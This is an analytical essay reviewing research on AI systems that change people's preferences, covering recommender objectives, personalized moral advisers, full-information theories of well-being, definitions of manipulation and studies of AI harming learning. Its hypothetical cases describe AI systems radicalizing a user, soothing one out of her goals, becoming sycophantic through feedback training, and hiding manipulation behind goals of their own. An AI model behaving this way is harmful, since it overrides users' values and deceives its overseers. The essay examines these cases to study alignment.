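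Most people would object to what the system does to Bob, but many would be glad to have Diana's trainer. The two cases have the same states, actions, transitions and scores, so a rule based only on these cannot forbid one and allow the other. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the model's structure may not be enough to identify the right way to resolve a conflict between a person's preferences.

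One reply is that the model leaves out whatever makes the two cases different, and that designers should add it. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on such gaps, but doubt that anyone could fill them all in practice. Some of the gaps are easy to name, though. Diana may have signed up for a trainer because she knows she tends to stay on the couch, whereas nobody suggests that Bob asked for conspiracy content. The trainer may tell her only true things about exercise, and she may be able to switch it off. A table of scores doesn't show who gave permission, which methods it covers or whether the person can withdraw it.

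### Eight ways to decide whose judgment counts

A system needs an objective, so its designers have to decide which θ to use to score each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing, most of which resemble objectives that other researchers already use. To show how these fail, they adapt an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He is not pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it and would score each step of that life at −10.

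In the table, θ₀ is the person's cognitive state at the start, θₜ their state at step t, and θₙ their state at the end. All totals are expected values. The last two columns give the optimal policy when Bob starts out uninterested in conspiracies and Derek starts out ambitious, with a horizon of several steps.

| Objective | What the system maximizes | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σₜ rₜ(θₜ) | Show the content | Do nothing |
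| Final reward | Σₜ rₜ(θₙ) | Show the content | Push him to write until the last step |
| Initial reward | Σₜ rₜ(θ₀) | Do nothing | Push him to write |
| Natural shifts | Σₜ of the average of rₜ(θ), weighting each θ by its probability at step t under inaction | Do nothing | Push him to write |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σₜ rₜ(θₜ), using only policies that do not influence the person | Do nothing | Do nothing |
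| Myopic reward | rₜ(θₜ) at the current step only | Do nothing | Push him to write |
| Privileged reward | Σₜ rₜ(θ*), where θ* is a cognitive state that the designers choose | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |
| ParetoUD | No single total: every θ must rate the policy at least as high as inaction | Do nothing | Do nothing |

Under **initial reward**, the assistant learns what Alice wants at the outset and serves that from then on. This seems a natural way to keep a promise to her, since it appears to give the assistant no reason to change her. One problem is what Carroll and colleagues call lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy content, and if he loses interest, it will work to bring him back. Relearning his preferences periodically may not help, because by then he will sincerely ask for more of the same.

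The paper illustrates a subtler kind of lock-in with *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game, in which a robot serves the initial preferences of a human player who likes delivering finished dishes. In this version of the game, doing a job makes the player enjoy it more. The robot therefore has a reason to stop the player from ever putting an onion in a pot, since a player who tried it might start to like it. A robot that maximized real-time reward would instead block the plates until the player gave in and learned to like onions. Each dish needs three onions, so the robot would have more chances to please a player who likes them.

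Serving someone's initial preferences can also push them away from those preferences, as Derek's case shows. The assistant makes him a poet because he originally wanted to be one, but in doing so it makes him stop wanting it. It then keeps him writing until the end of the horizon. Carroll and colleagues label this undesirable, though they say that readers may disagree with such labels. Derek's case seems more debatable than Bob's. He initially wants to write even if it makes him unhappy, and on some desire theories of well-being, getting him to write would benefit him. It is much harder to defend keeping him at it after years of misery, when he knows what the life is like and wants to stop.

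The **natural shifts** objective is meant to avoid lock-in. The assistant scores each step by the preferences the person would probably have had by then without it. If Alice would have relaxed her diet after a year anyway, the assistant then serves her relaxed preferences. But people do not always develop well when left alone, and an assistant with this objective gives no weight to improvements they would not have made on their own. A therapy chatbot would judge its work by the outlook its user would have had without therapy. The objective would not help Derek either, since he would have stayed ambitious without the assistant.

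Under **constrained real-time reward**, the assistant chooses the policy with the highest real-time reward among those that don't influence the person's cognitive state. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only such policy is to do nothing. Because cognitive states include beliefs, a strict version would even stop a tutor from teaching.

**Myopic reward** counts only the next step, so clickbait scores very well under it. It can be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. A video service may choose one video at a time, but base each choice on how long it predicts the user will keep watching over the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that if the service keeps retraining its predictions on the results of its own recommendations, and the predictions are accurate enough, its choices will converge on those of a system that plans ahead.

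**Privileged reward** lets the designers pick one cognitive state, θ*, as the authority. An attractive candidate is the person's reflective preference, but Carroll and colleagues give two reasons why a system is unlikely to learn it. Nobody can put a person into an ideal frame of mind and ask them, and inferring the preference from what people say and do would require an accurate model of all their biases, which researchers do not have. Designers who choose some θ* anyway are deciding for the person which of their preferences is the real one. Even a good choice of θ* does not solve Derek's problem, because satisfying it may change the person into somebody else.

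### Can later approval justify the influence?

**Final reward** assumes that people judge best in hindsight, so the system looks for the course of action the person will rate most highly at the end. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, does something similar. People compare a model's answers, and training rewards the ones they prefer. They judge an answer after reading all of it, by which time it may have flattered them or changed their minds. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why chatbots become sycophantic. The comparison with final reward is loose, because the same training looks myopic if the whole answer is treated as a single step.

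In *Justifying Paternalism* (1977), the philosopher Rosemary Carter made a related argument that interfering with someone can be justified by the consent they give later. The idea is appealing because many adults are glad that their parents made them practice the piano, and it seems unreasonable to keep objecting on behalf of the children they used to be. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed a similar test for nudges in 2019. As Carroll and colleagues report it, a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off "as judged by themselves" afterwards.

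The contented Alice passes this test easily, and so does Bob. Under final reward, the system has a reason to influence Bob even over a single step, because he will look back on that step as a conspiracy theorist and score it at 100 instead of 10. If a system can influence who a person becomes, that person's later approval is poor evidence that the help was good. The result is absurd in Derek's case, where the optimal policy pushes him to write at every step but the last and then stops, apparently so that he ends up ambitious again and admires in retrospect the years he hated.

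Feinberg rejected all appeals to later gratitude. Alice's gratitude has a more specific problem, which is that her assistant produced it, whereas a patient who recovers from mania can judge by her own standards that her doctors deserve thanks.

But this reply cannot rule out every case in which the helper has shaped the person's judgment. Piano lessons help create the taste that leads the grown child to approve of them, and few people would call that gratitude worthless. Telling the lessons apart from the soothing requires an account of manipulation, which depends on how the helper caused the change, not on how the person feels at the end.

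In 2022, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed a stricter test, which requires the person to judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. That rules out what the assistant does to Alice, since she would have rejected it at the start. The test can still allow what Diana's trainer does, because Pettigrew applies it to a person's overall judgment, which gives some weight to the values they hold at other times as well as their values at that moment. Diana can hate the idea of getting off the couch and still think, all things considered, that the trainer should make her do it. An Alice who wants a burger at eleven at night may likewise think, on balance, that the assistant should refuse.

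### Influence that every version of the person would accept

**ParetoUD**, the last of the eight objectives, extends Pettigrew's test to long sequences of actions. Carroll and colleagues call a policy *unambiguously desirable* (the "UD" in the name) if every cognitive state that the person could reach rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. With V(θ, policy) for the expected total that a policy earns when θ scores every step, the condition is:

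V(θ, policy) ≥ V(θ, inaction) for every reachable θ

Inaction always passes, because it is exactly as good as itself. To avoid defaulting to inaction needlessly, the system must choose a policy that is Pareto efficient among those that pass. This means that no other passing policy is better according to one θ without being worse according to another.

Carroll and colleagues use the example of Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, to show how the rule can allow influence. Taylor the would-be cook and Taylor the would-be teacher disagree about which career is better, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage Taylor in either direction. An advantage of the rule is that it never adds up scores from different cognitive states or assumes that they share a scale.

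Its main weakness is that agreement of this kind is rare. Inaction is the best policy for the original Bob, so every other policy fails the test. The same is true for tired Diana, so the rule forbids the personal trainer as well as the conspiracy content. Any reachable θ can rule out a policy, including a θ that the person would reach only if the system manipulated them. A reading list that the real Bob would enjoy might fail because he would object to it if the system had radicalized him. Where the rule does permit influence, it may permit too much. It lets the system push Taylor into either of two careers, though most people would want Taylor to make that decision.

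The result also depends on what "doing nothing" means. The second version of Alice's story is clear enough, because the original Alice would rather have no assistant than one that soothes her out of her diet. In the first version, if doing nothing means that the assistant places no order and Alice goes without, then ordering the burger is worse according to the Alice who made the first request, so the assistant must not do it. But Carroll and colleagues want to compare the system with a world in which it does not exist, where Alice would probably order the burger herself. Ordering it for her then makes no version of her worse off. A refusal that kept her from getting the burger would fail the test, because the Alice who wants it would be worse off than if she had no assistant.

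Carroll and colleagues accept that the baseline is hard to specify, and that their reward functions can express only indirectly what people think about being influenced. The second limitation may matter more for Alice, because her first request was about which of her later wishes the assistant should obey, and a score for each meal captures very little of that. Carroll and colleagues suggest that future models could let people evaluate the change from one reward function to another.

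### Rules for how preferences may change

Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran take up that suggestion in *Constructive Alignment*, which they presented at a workshop on machine ethics in January 2026. They object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction, and they think influence is unavoidable and not bad in itself. They propose limits on how a system may change a person, rather than a choice of which θ to satisfy. Within those limits, the system tries to improve the person's well-being, which it can only estimate.

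Their model separates some things that Carroll and colleagues combine. It tracks a person's beliefs apart from their preferences, and divides the preferences into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. It also distinguishes what the system does from how its designers set up the interaction, such as how a choice is framed. The five limits are as follows.

- *Inner coherence*: the conflict between a person's layers of preference, added up over time, must stay below some tolerance.
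- *Reflective endorsement*: the person's dissatisfaction with how things went, judged from their preferences at the end, must stay below some tolerance.
- *Bounded influence*: at each step, the distance between the person's expected preferences with the system and their expected preferences under a baseline must not exceed a maximum δ. The sum of those distances must not exceed a total budget B.
- *Epistemic integrity*: the system must not make the person's factual errors worse, in expectation, where those errors affect what they want.
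- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less sure the system is about what the person wants, the more it should preserve their options.

The soothing assistant satisfies reflective endorsement, since Alice ends up content, so this limit is open to the same objection as final reward. It may well satisfy inner coherence too. Alice began with a conflict between wanting burgers and wanting to be healthy, and the assistant resolved it by getting her to stop caring about her health. *Constructive Alignment* describes coherence as bringing everyday goals back into line with a person's deeper commitments, but it limits the amount of disagreement between them, which falls whichever of the two changes.

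Epistemic integrity would stop the assistant from telling Alice that fast food is harmless, but the assistant could still tell her, truthfully, that worrying is unpleasant and life is short. Requiring it to preserve her options might help, since illness would remove many of them. But that limit matters most when the assistant is unsure what Alice wants, and it has little reason to be unsure if she is content.

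That leaves bounded influence as the main protection, but it measures the size and speed of a change, not its direction. A limit that lets a trainer turn Diana into someone who exercises may also let an assistant turn Alice into someone who has stopped trying. The measure can also miss large changes because it compares averages. If a system were equally likely to push a person toward either of two opposite extremes, the average might not move at all. Carroll and colleagues' definition would catch this because it compares the probabilities of all possible outcomes.

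*Constructive Alignment* leaves the tolerances, the influence budget and the baseline for others to set. The right baseline may vary, and for an educational system it might be what a human tutor would have done. Kanwal and Tran warn that no intervention is a poor baseline when a person is already on a harmful course, such as addiction, where protecting their agency may require changing what they want. They acknowledge that their framework cannot determine which changes are improvements without further value judgments. Their limits could still slow the soothing assistant down and make its effect on Alice easier to notice, but somebody would have to decide that talking her out of her diet was a change for the worse.

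## An adviser that steers people towards who they want to be

An assistant could ask Alice who she would like to become and help her become that person, instead of choosing which version of her to satisfy. The philosopher Benjamin Lang proposes an AI adviser that works this way in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (2025).

Lang contrasts this adviser with ones that have a built-in creed, such as a utilitarian or Calvinist chatbot. People have little reason to consult one of those unless they already accept its creed, and its values stay the same when theirs change. Lang's adviser starts without a moral theory and learns what its user values from questionnaires, interviews and perhaps data such as search history and purchases. He recommends combining what people say with what the data show, because people can lack insight into themselves and data can mislead. *Toward Personal Intelligence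 Through Cooperative Observation* (2026) warns that a system that treats the behavior it predicts as behavior the user endorses may reinforce habits the user wants to break.

The adviser builds two models from this information. One, the "digital duplicate", represents the user as they are now. The other represents their aspirational self, the person they would like to be. When the user asks a question, the adviser compares the two models and gives the answer it predicts is most likely to narrow the gap between them.

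In Lang's example, a user is staying with a generous host who offers them a meat dish, and the user asks the adviser whether to eat it. If the user hopes to be a strict vegetarian, the adviser will presumably suggest declining, and it might help them do so politely. If they only hope to be more thoughtful about what they eat, thinking it over and then accepting the dish could count as progress. The adviser takes no position in either case on whether eating meat is wrong. Lang says it should only tell users what it thinks they would tell themselves if they were more like the person they wish they were.

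The aspirational self can also include wishes about how to reach a goal. Lang's example is someone who wants to lose 20 pounds by Christmas through diet and lifestyle changes, but not in a single month by any means necessary. The runner expressed no such wishes to the coach.

### When the guest disowns her ideal

Suppose the guest is a lapsed vegetarian who told the adviser in the spring that she wanted to give up meat again. The adviser reminds her of this at the host's table, and she replies that this isn't who she wants to be. Lang sees three possible explanations: the adviser misunderstood her from the start, she has changed her mind, or she still holds the ideal and is denying it because the stew smells good. Philosophers call the third akrasia, or weakness of will.

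If she is honest and knows herself well, the first two are easy to tell apart, because she will say either that she *never* wanted to be a vegetarian or that she *no longer* does. But a person who is giving in to temptation will also say one of these things, and may believe it.

Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem. An adviser that "drops anchor" keeps the values the user began with and will miss real changes, while one that "chases the horizon" adopts whatever the user says now and will help her make excuses. Carroll and colleagues' assistants faced a similar choice between serving someone's initial preferences and their current ones. Lang looks for evidence of whether the user has really changed or is making excuses.

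Lang borrows an account of akrasia from the philosopher Agnes Callard. Someone with one day in a town may have to choose between a hike and a concert, but can love both without contradiction. The guest's two outlooks do contradict each other. From the one she endorses after deliberation, the taste of meat is no reason at all to eat it, but from the other it is an excellent reason. Lang thinks the adviser should side with the endorsed outlook by default.

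An adviser should not always hold people to their considered values, because a weaker, conflicting outlook may be a new value they do not yet understand. Lang mentions Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery though he believes this is wrong. An adviser that held Huck to his considered values would have told him to turn Jim in.

### Settling it by argument

Lang's solution is for the adviser and the user to reason together, which he calls co-reasoning. In his example, a user who had hoped to live as a utilitarian rejects utilitarianism as too demanding after the adviser suggests giving excess wealth to charity. The adviser asks whether the user used to believe in the theory, what they felt when they heard the suggestion, and why the theory no longer seems right. It might also ask whether they have risen to demanding ideals before, and what makes this ideal different. The user can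 question the adviser in return, and it must be able to explain its doubts.

The more abrupt, significant and poorly explained the change, the more the user has to say to defend it. He only has to show that his values have changed, not that the new ones are better. Lang suggests that feeling one has betrayed oneself points to weakness of will, while feeling estranged from the old ideal points to a real change. If the evidence is unclear, the adviser leaves its models unchanged and waits.

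These signs seem weak, since someone who sincerely left a strict church ten years ago may still feel guilty on Sunday mornings. The rule for unclear cases also favors the old values. Lang stresses that the adviser doesn't veto anything and holds users to account only by refusing to revise its models without good reasons. That is a mild sanction for the guest, who can eat the stew anyway, but it would be much heavier if the same system also ordered her groceries.

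Like the inner conflict that *Constructive Alignment* tries to limit, the gap between the two models can shrink through a change on either side, so a system trained only to make it small might talk the guest out of her ideal. Lang recognizes that an adviser could change its users' values while describing them, because people tend to trust machines too readily and may come to fit a false description of themselves. He recommends a cautious conversational style by default, but a system that speaks cautiously can still argue for giving up on an ideal.

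### Do people want an adviser that argues with them?

Lang is counting on people to accept an adviser that uses their own values to reach conclusions they may not like. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) ran a related experiment with 121 adults in the US and the UK. Participants filled in a 21-item questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas that each set two values against each other. In one, the user must choose between going to a close friend's birthday party and staying home to prepare for a work presentation. The researchers treated the party as the "favored" decision for anyone who scored higher on caring for others than on achievement.

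Three AI advisers, which participants knew only by color, replied to every dilemma. The table shows the replies for someone who puts caring first. It also shows how often participants chose each adviser as the one they would ask about a similar decision, across all eight dilemmas.

| Adviser | Advice about the party | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Favored decision, participant's values | Go, because being there shows Maya that you care | 31% |
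| Favored decision, competing value | Go, because it shows competence and helps your reputation | 29% |
| Opposite decision, participant's values | Stay home, because caring for Maya also means not overextending yourself | 40% |

The adviser that reasoned from people's own values to the opposite decision beat the others by about 8 and 10 percentage points, both statistically significant differences. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative when it is based on things they care about. They note that they did not measure whether anyone reconsidered a decision.

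This is encouraging for Lang, but there is a more mundane explanation. The researchers inferred each favored decision from the questionnaire, and someone who cares a great deal about friends may still want to stay home. Only one of the three advisers ever recommended the opposite decision, so participants who leaned that way had one adviser to choose, while the others could split between two. Together, those two got 60% of the choices. Whether their reasons matched the participant's values made no detectable difference (31% against 29%). The experiment shows that people often pick an adviser whose recommendation differs from what a questionnaire would predict, but it is weaker evidence that they want an adviser to disagree with them.

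In the second half of the experiment, participants considered using the same advisers for new tasks, such as making an apology, donating to charity or screening job applicants, and could now turn down all three advisers. They rejected all three in 12% of choices about which to consult, and in 38% of choices about which to let act for them in the same tasks. The contrary adviser also lost its lead, although participants were now choosing without seeing what the advisers would say. So even when a system reasons from someone's own values, they may be willing to hear its advice but not to let it act for them.

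### Who else might be steering

The philosopher Matthieu Queloz objects to personalized advisers. His commentary *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* (2025) draws on the idea that truths about values don't form a tidy system. He also argues, as Lang reports it, that a system that extrapolates from someone's past values predicts something the person has to decide. Lang accepts this objection to an adviser that dictates, but thinks co-reasoning leaves the decision with the user.

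Queloz's second objection is political. In *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), he applies the "liberalism of fear", the view, associated with the political theorist Judith Shklar, that a liberal society should prevent the worst abuses of power before it pursues the greatest good. Here the worst abuse would be someone else using the adviser to manipulate the people who confide in it. Queloz also doubts that the user and the adviser can reason together as equals. If they disagree about what the user values, the adviser can reply that she felt differently on 132 earlier occasions and that today is an outlier. He also worries that such advisers would turn injustices into self-improvement projects. A worker with two jobs who never has time to cook might get help with meal planning when the real problem is low wages.

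He proposes three constraints. Preventing domination should take priority over helping people fulfill their aspirations. The public should be able to contest the norms that developers build in. And designers should recognize that some civic burdens can't be turned into personal goals.

Lang replied in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (2025) that his design, if companies follow it, rules out interference by third parties. Once the adviser has a user, it takes in information from that user alone. Its only outside commitments are those it needs to work at all, such as basic logic, standards of evidence and a theory of how values change, and developers could disclose some of these. Lang grants that making companies comply, and checking that they do, is a separate and difficult problem. As for the 132 occasions, he thinks strong evidence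 *should* be hard to resist. If thirty friends and relatives told you the same thing, or you found the pattern in your own journal, you would take it seriously. He accepts Queloz's first constraint and, with some reservations, the second. He rejects the third because an adviser that pushed civic ideals on its users would no longer be personal.

Lang's reply about third parties is not very reassuring. Queloz is worried about the advisers that companies will actually sell, and closing the channel after an adviser meets its user does not change what developers trained into it beforehand. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) argues that today's large platforms are likely to shape the market for AI agents, partly because they have unparalleled access to users and their data and can buy or obstruct competitors. Mill's unease about advisers who profit from their advice applies fairly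 strongly to these platforms.

The journal comparison also has a weakness. A journal's writer decides what an entry means, but the adviser decides what counts as one of the 132 occasions. A long record is also good evidence of what the guest used to value but much poorer evidence that she still values it, because if she has just sincerely changed her mind, every earlier occasion will count against the change.

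### What a fully informed version of you would want

Lang's aspirational self resembles the older philosophical idea that what is good for someone depends on what they would want if they knew everything relevant. Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), gives the example of Lonnie, a dehydrated traveler who can drink milk or water. Milk would make him feel worse and water better, whatever he wants.

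To generalize this, Railton imagines giving a person, A, complete knowledge of himself and his circumstances, along with unlimited powers of reasoning and imagination. He calls the result A+. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to be in A's actual position. A+ must advise A rather than choose for himself, because their needs can differ. A fully informed Lonnie would already know what was wrong and have no use for a doctor's diagnosis, but the real Lonnie might need one badly. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) explains that Railton worded the test this way to avoid confusing what A+ would want for himself with what is good for A.

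David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubts that anybody could be A+. To compare all the lives open to a person, A+ would have to know what each is like from the inside. This may be impossible for some lives, since part of what it is like to grow up Amish may be not knowing much about the alternatives. If A+ sampled the lives one after another, the earlier ones would affect how he experienced the later ones. Wiping his memory each time would prevent that, but he would eventually have to recall all the lives at once, and it is not obvious that one mind could hold so many conflicting outlooks or rank them fairly. Sobel also suggests that so perfect a being might see an ordinary life much as we see life after severe brain damage, and advise the person accordingly.

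Connie Rosati questions why anyone should listen to A+. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her work, she holds that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Full information might change someone so thoroughly that the result would be a stranger to them. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, describes Rosati's further objection that Railton's approach identifies a person with their present motives, even though their ideal of themselves may conflict with those motives. For example, the lapsed vegetarian's ideal conflicts with most of her present appetites, which favor the stew. Beaulieu replies that her ideal is itself one of her motives, so a fully informed version of her would take it into account. That seems right, but more information about stew and pigs may not settle how much weight the ideal should get against the appetites.

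Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, extended the idea from one person to all of humanity in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his simplest example, one of two boxes contains a diamond. You guess that it is in box A and choose that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that, in a sense, you want box B. He proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more the people they wished they were. The AI would act only where these wishes agree.

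In the box example, anyone can show you the diamond and you will agree at once. Yudkowsky used "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. As the distance grows, the wish looks less like permission, because the person hasn't expressed it and might object if they heard it. There may also be nothing to check the extrapolation against. Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* examines views on which a person's idealized attitudes *make* things valuable to them, rather than reveal a value that was already there. On such a view, if two reasonable ways of idealizing the same person give different answers, no further fact shows which is correct, and someone has to choose.

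Lang's version is more modest, which helps in practice. The guest's aspirational self may be badly informed, but she described it herself and can examine it and object to it.

### What the guest has agreed to

Suppose the adviser is right that the guest still wants to be a vegetarian. Lang describes methods it might use, ranging from factual claims worded as neutrally as possible to stirring up her emotions and exploiting her biases. He would let users choose how forceful the adviser should be, with the restrained end of that range as the default. He concedes that informed consent is difficult here, because it is hard to predict how a customized system will behave or affect its user.

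Researchers are already studying some of the more forceful methods. *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026) describes systems that produce images or videos of users as their future or ideal selves, for instance doing what they aim to do. In theory, more vivid and plausible portrayals should be more motivating. An image of herself happily turning down the stew might help the guest, and there seems to be little wrong with showing it to her if she asked for it.

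Problems arise when the system supplies the ideal itself. *Rewriting the Self* (2026) studied AI tools that help people reframe negative thoughts. Suggesting new qualities for users to aspire to could strongly motivate them, but it could also seem to be "pre-committing" them to a future self they had never agreed to. The study recommends letting users help create the aspired self when the goal is growth. It also reports that when a suggestion was far from how people saw themselves, they preferred the AI to speak as an outsider and call them "you". That wording leaves the user free to answer that the description doesn't fit.

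Giving reasons also offers some protection. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people rarely adopted moral advice from an AI when the justification was bad. That should help the guest against a clumsy adviser, but less against one that can produce a good justification for almost anything. To resist that kind of adviser, she would need some way to tell advice from manipulation.

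### Can anyone define manipulation?

In his 2026 essay *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that nobody has found a definition that separates the two. ("Corrigibility" is an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, and an "ontology" here is a set of basic concepts for describing the world.) Byrnes wants a definition that developers could build into a future AI with long-range goals of its own, and he declines to comment on today's language models.

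Byrnes begins with how people ordinarily think about manipulation. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, the press seems to be Bob's doing because we trace it to his will rather than yours. Byrnes thinks this assumes that the will itself has no cause. But everyone's desires have causes, including hunger, upbringing and other people's remarks. An AI that could predict exactly how each remark would change a person's mind would have little use for the idea that some of that person's choices begin with them. People also tend to call influence "manipulation" when they dislike it. Byrnes points out that a famous self-help book is called *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, and nobody would have used "manipulate" in the title.

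He then goes through several ways in which a more exact definition might work.

Max Harms, who also works on AI safety, suggested in 2024 that an AI should be penalized for moving people's values away from what they would have been had it done nothing. He called this a stopgap because it would penalize good advice as well as manipulation. Byrnes objected that even plain facts change what people want. Harms replied that his proposal concerns what people ultimately value, not their plans for getting it. The AI may tell him that the store is closed, which changes only his plan to go there, but it should not change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. Byrnes then added a note saying that he may have overstated his objection, but that he had no good idea how to build Harms's distinction into the kind of AI he studies.

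The distinction is useful, and it would let the adviser tell the guest that there is pork in the stew. But the guest asked to become someone who cares more about animals, and an adviser that kept her values where they would have been without it could not help her do that. Harms allows a story that counteracts some other pressure on a person's values, which would cover a few cases like hers. His caution makes sense for an untrustworthy and very powerful AI, but it is too strict for an adviser whose user wants to change.

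Alternatively, an AI might be giving counsel if it moves people toward what they would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions, and manipulating them if it moves them away. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering, but he isn't sure that such reflection would have a definite result or that we would like it. Someone with infinite time to think might go mad. He also has no idea how to train an AI to have such an abstract goal. More basically, this definition depends only on where a person ends up, so if the guest would become a vegetarian after ideal reflection, frightening her with an invented story about food poisoning would count as counsel.

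**Indifference to what the person concludes.** The AI could supply relevant information without trying to change what people want in any particular way. Byrnes says this fits ordinary intuitions well, but he rejects it because he wants future AI systems to explain difficult and surprising truths, and he doubts that a system can do that without caring whether the listener understands. One commenter on the essay suggested that the AI could aim for people to fully understand the evidence and arguments, but not for them to reach a particular belief. That is roughly how a good teacher handles a controversial topic. It would suit the guest's adviser when she is reconsidering her ideal, but less so when she has asked for help sticking to it, because then she wants the adviser to care about the outcome.

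Penalizing an AI for having large effects might discourage it from manipulating people, since changing someone's goals usually has large effects later on. But the penalty would also discourage good counsel, which, as Byrnes says, changes people's goals too. A true sentence about farming could alter what the guest eats for thirty years, while a lie about the ingredients might affect a single dinner, so the penalty would favor the lie.

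Other replies to Byrnes accept that there may be no exact definition and look for something workable. Abram Demski, an AI researcher, starts from the idea that people normally trust their future opinions because they expect to have learned something by then. They make exceptions when they expect to be drunk or gaslit. He calls a change of opinion legitimate if it comes from a process the person would trust in this way. Many people don't want to try heroin, even though they predict they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't regard that as a legitimate way to change. Demski says that "legitimate" is only a convenient term, and that what makes a process legitimate remains a big question. Still, his approach lets the guest judge a method before anyone uses it on her, when her judgment is most useful.

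Another commenter proposed letting people judge borderline cases. Users could tell the AI not to do anything they would consider manipulative, and to report whatever comes close. The reply was that an AI which slightly prefers a future full of pink ponies would look for methods that the user doesn't find manipulative during the conversation but would be appalled to watch from outside. This is a serious problem for a system with goals of its own, but regular reports seem like a sensible precaution for an adviser without hidden aims.

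One commenter wrote that when people agree to manipulation in advance, it becomes guidance, therapy or life coaching. Another replied that consenting to therapy means predicting, from what you know of the therapist, that you will find the changes beneficial, and that it doesn't commit you to calling everything the therapist does "help". The second view is better, because the guest gave the adviser permission on the assumption that it would behave in certain ways, and her permission doesn't cover other behavior.

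### How a change of values comes about

Nora Ammann's *The Value Change Problem* takes an approach close to Demski's but describes the process of value change in more detail. Ammann argues that because people's values are malleable and AI systems increasingly affect how those values change, AI systems should not cause illegitimate changes or hinder legitimate ones.

Ammann illustrates the difference with two people who come to love jazz. Daniel once fell asleep at a jazz concert but suspects he is missing something. He listens attentively for weeks, struggles at first and gradually learns to love the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. They end up with the same taste, so whatever is wrong in Elsa's case must lie in how she acquired it. Ammann proposes looking at how far the person directed the process and whether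 they could slow, stop or redirect it.

Finley's case is harder to judge. A recommendation system shows Finley many videos about the joys of jazz, and within a few weeks Finley is obsessed. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley did not set out to appreciate jazz. The company also has a financial interest in keeping people watching, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use. Ammann considers this change neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

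One reader objected that some changes may be like crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. A person might endorse such a change beforehand and afterwards, yet be unable to turn back in the middle. Ammann accepts that her standard would rule out some good changes. For example, it would forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone peaceful, unless people could somehow back out. She thinks giving up the standard would risk much worse.

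Self-binding directives are a partial exception, but they are meant for episodes that impair the patient's judgment. The dinner guest's judgment isn't impaired, so the adviser should be quiet if she tells it to.

Lang's adviser is more likely to violate Ammann's second requirement than the first. By demanding reasons and citing the record, it could hold the guest to an ideal she has outgrown. The adviser can reasonably remember what she said in the spring and doubt a change of heart that comes when the stew is served. If she still says the next morning that she no longer wants to be a vegetarian, it can ask her why, but it should then update its model of her even if her reasons are poor.

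## A learner who asks for the finished answer

The lapsed vegetarian told her adviser that she no longer held her ideal. People can also keep an ideal but ask for something that doesn't serve it. Suppose a bookkeeper tells an AI assistant in March that she wants to get better at programming. For a few weeks she asks it how loops work and why her code fails. By May she sends only requests such as "write a script that merges these two spreadsheets and removes the duplicates", and she copies whatever comes back.

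The learner has said she wants to learn and has also asked for the finished script, and she has taken neither back. The assistant could hand over the script, have her write part of it, or ask which she wants. Unlike Alice, she has never asked anyone to refuse her, and unlike a patient in a manic episode, she is thinking clearly. One script matters very little, but a helper that answers her every day could make a real difference to whether she ever learns.

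### Does a finished answer hurt the learner?

If copying working code taught people as much as writing it, her two statements would not conflict. Recent randomized experiments suggest that it doesn't.

Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. In each session, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the students practiced, and then they took an exam without any help. During practice, some classes had only their notes and textbooks, some had a chatbot that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and some had a tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers. On the practice problems, students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than students without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, students who had practiced with the plain chatbot scored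 17% lower than students who had practiced without AI, while those who had practiced with the tutor scored about the same.

The tutoring version avoided most of the harm, but its users did no better on the exam than students with a textbook, despite much higher practice scores. Teachers had also given it correct solutions and common mistakes, which the plain chatbot lacked, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the difference came from withholding answers. Students who used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and the bookkeeper might not notice either.

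Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people more like her in an Anthropic paper, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They had 52 programmers complete tasks with an unfamiliar Python library and randomly gave about half of them an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the programmers with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assistant didn't save a statistically significant amount of time either. People who had it write everything tended to learn little, while some who asked it to explain its code, or asked only about concepts, did well. But the participants chose how to use it, so the ones who asked for explanations may already have been more curious.

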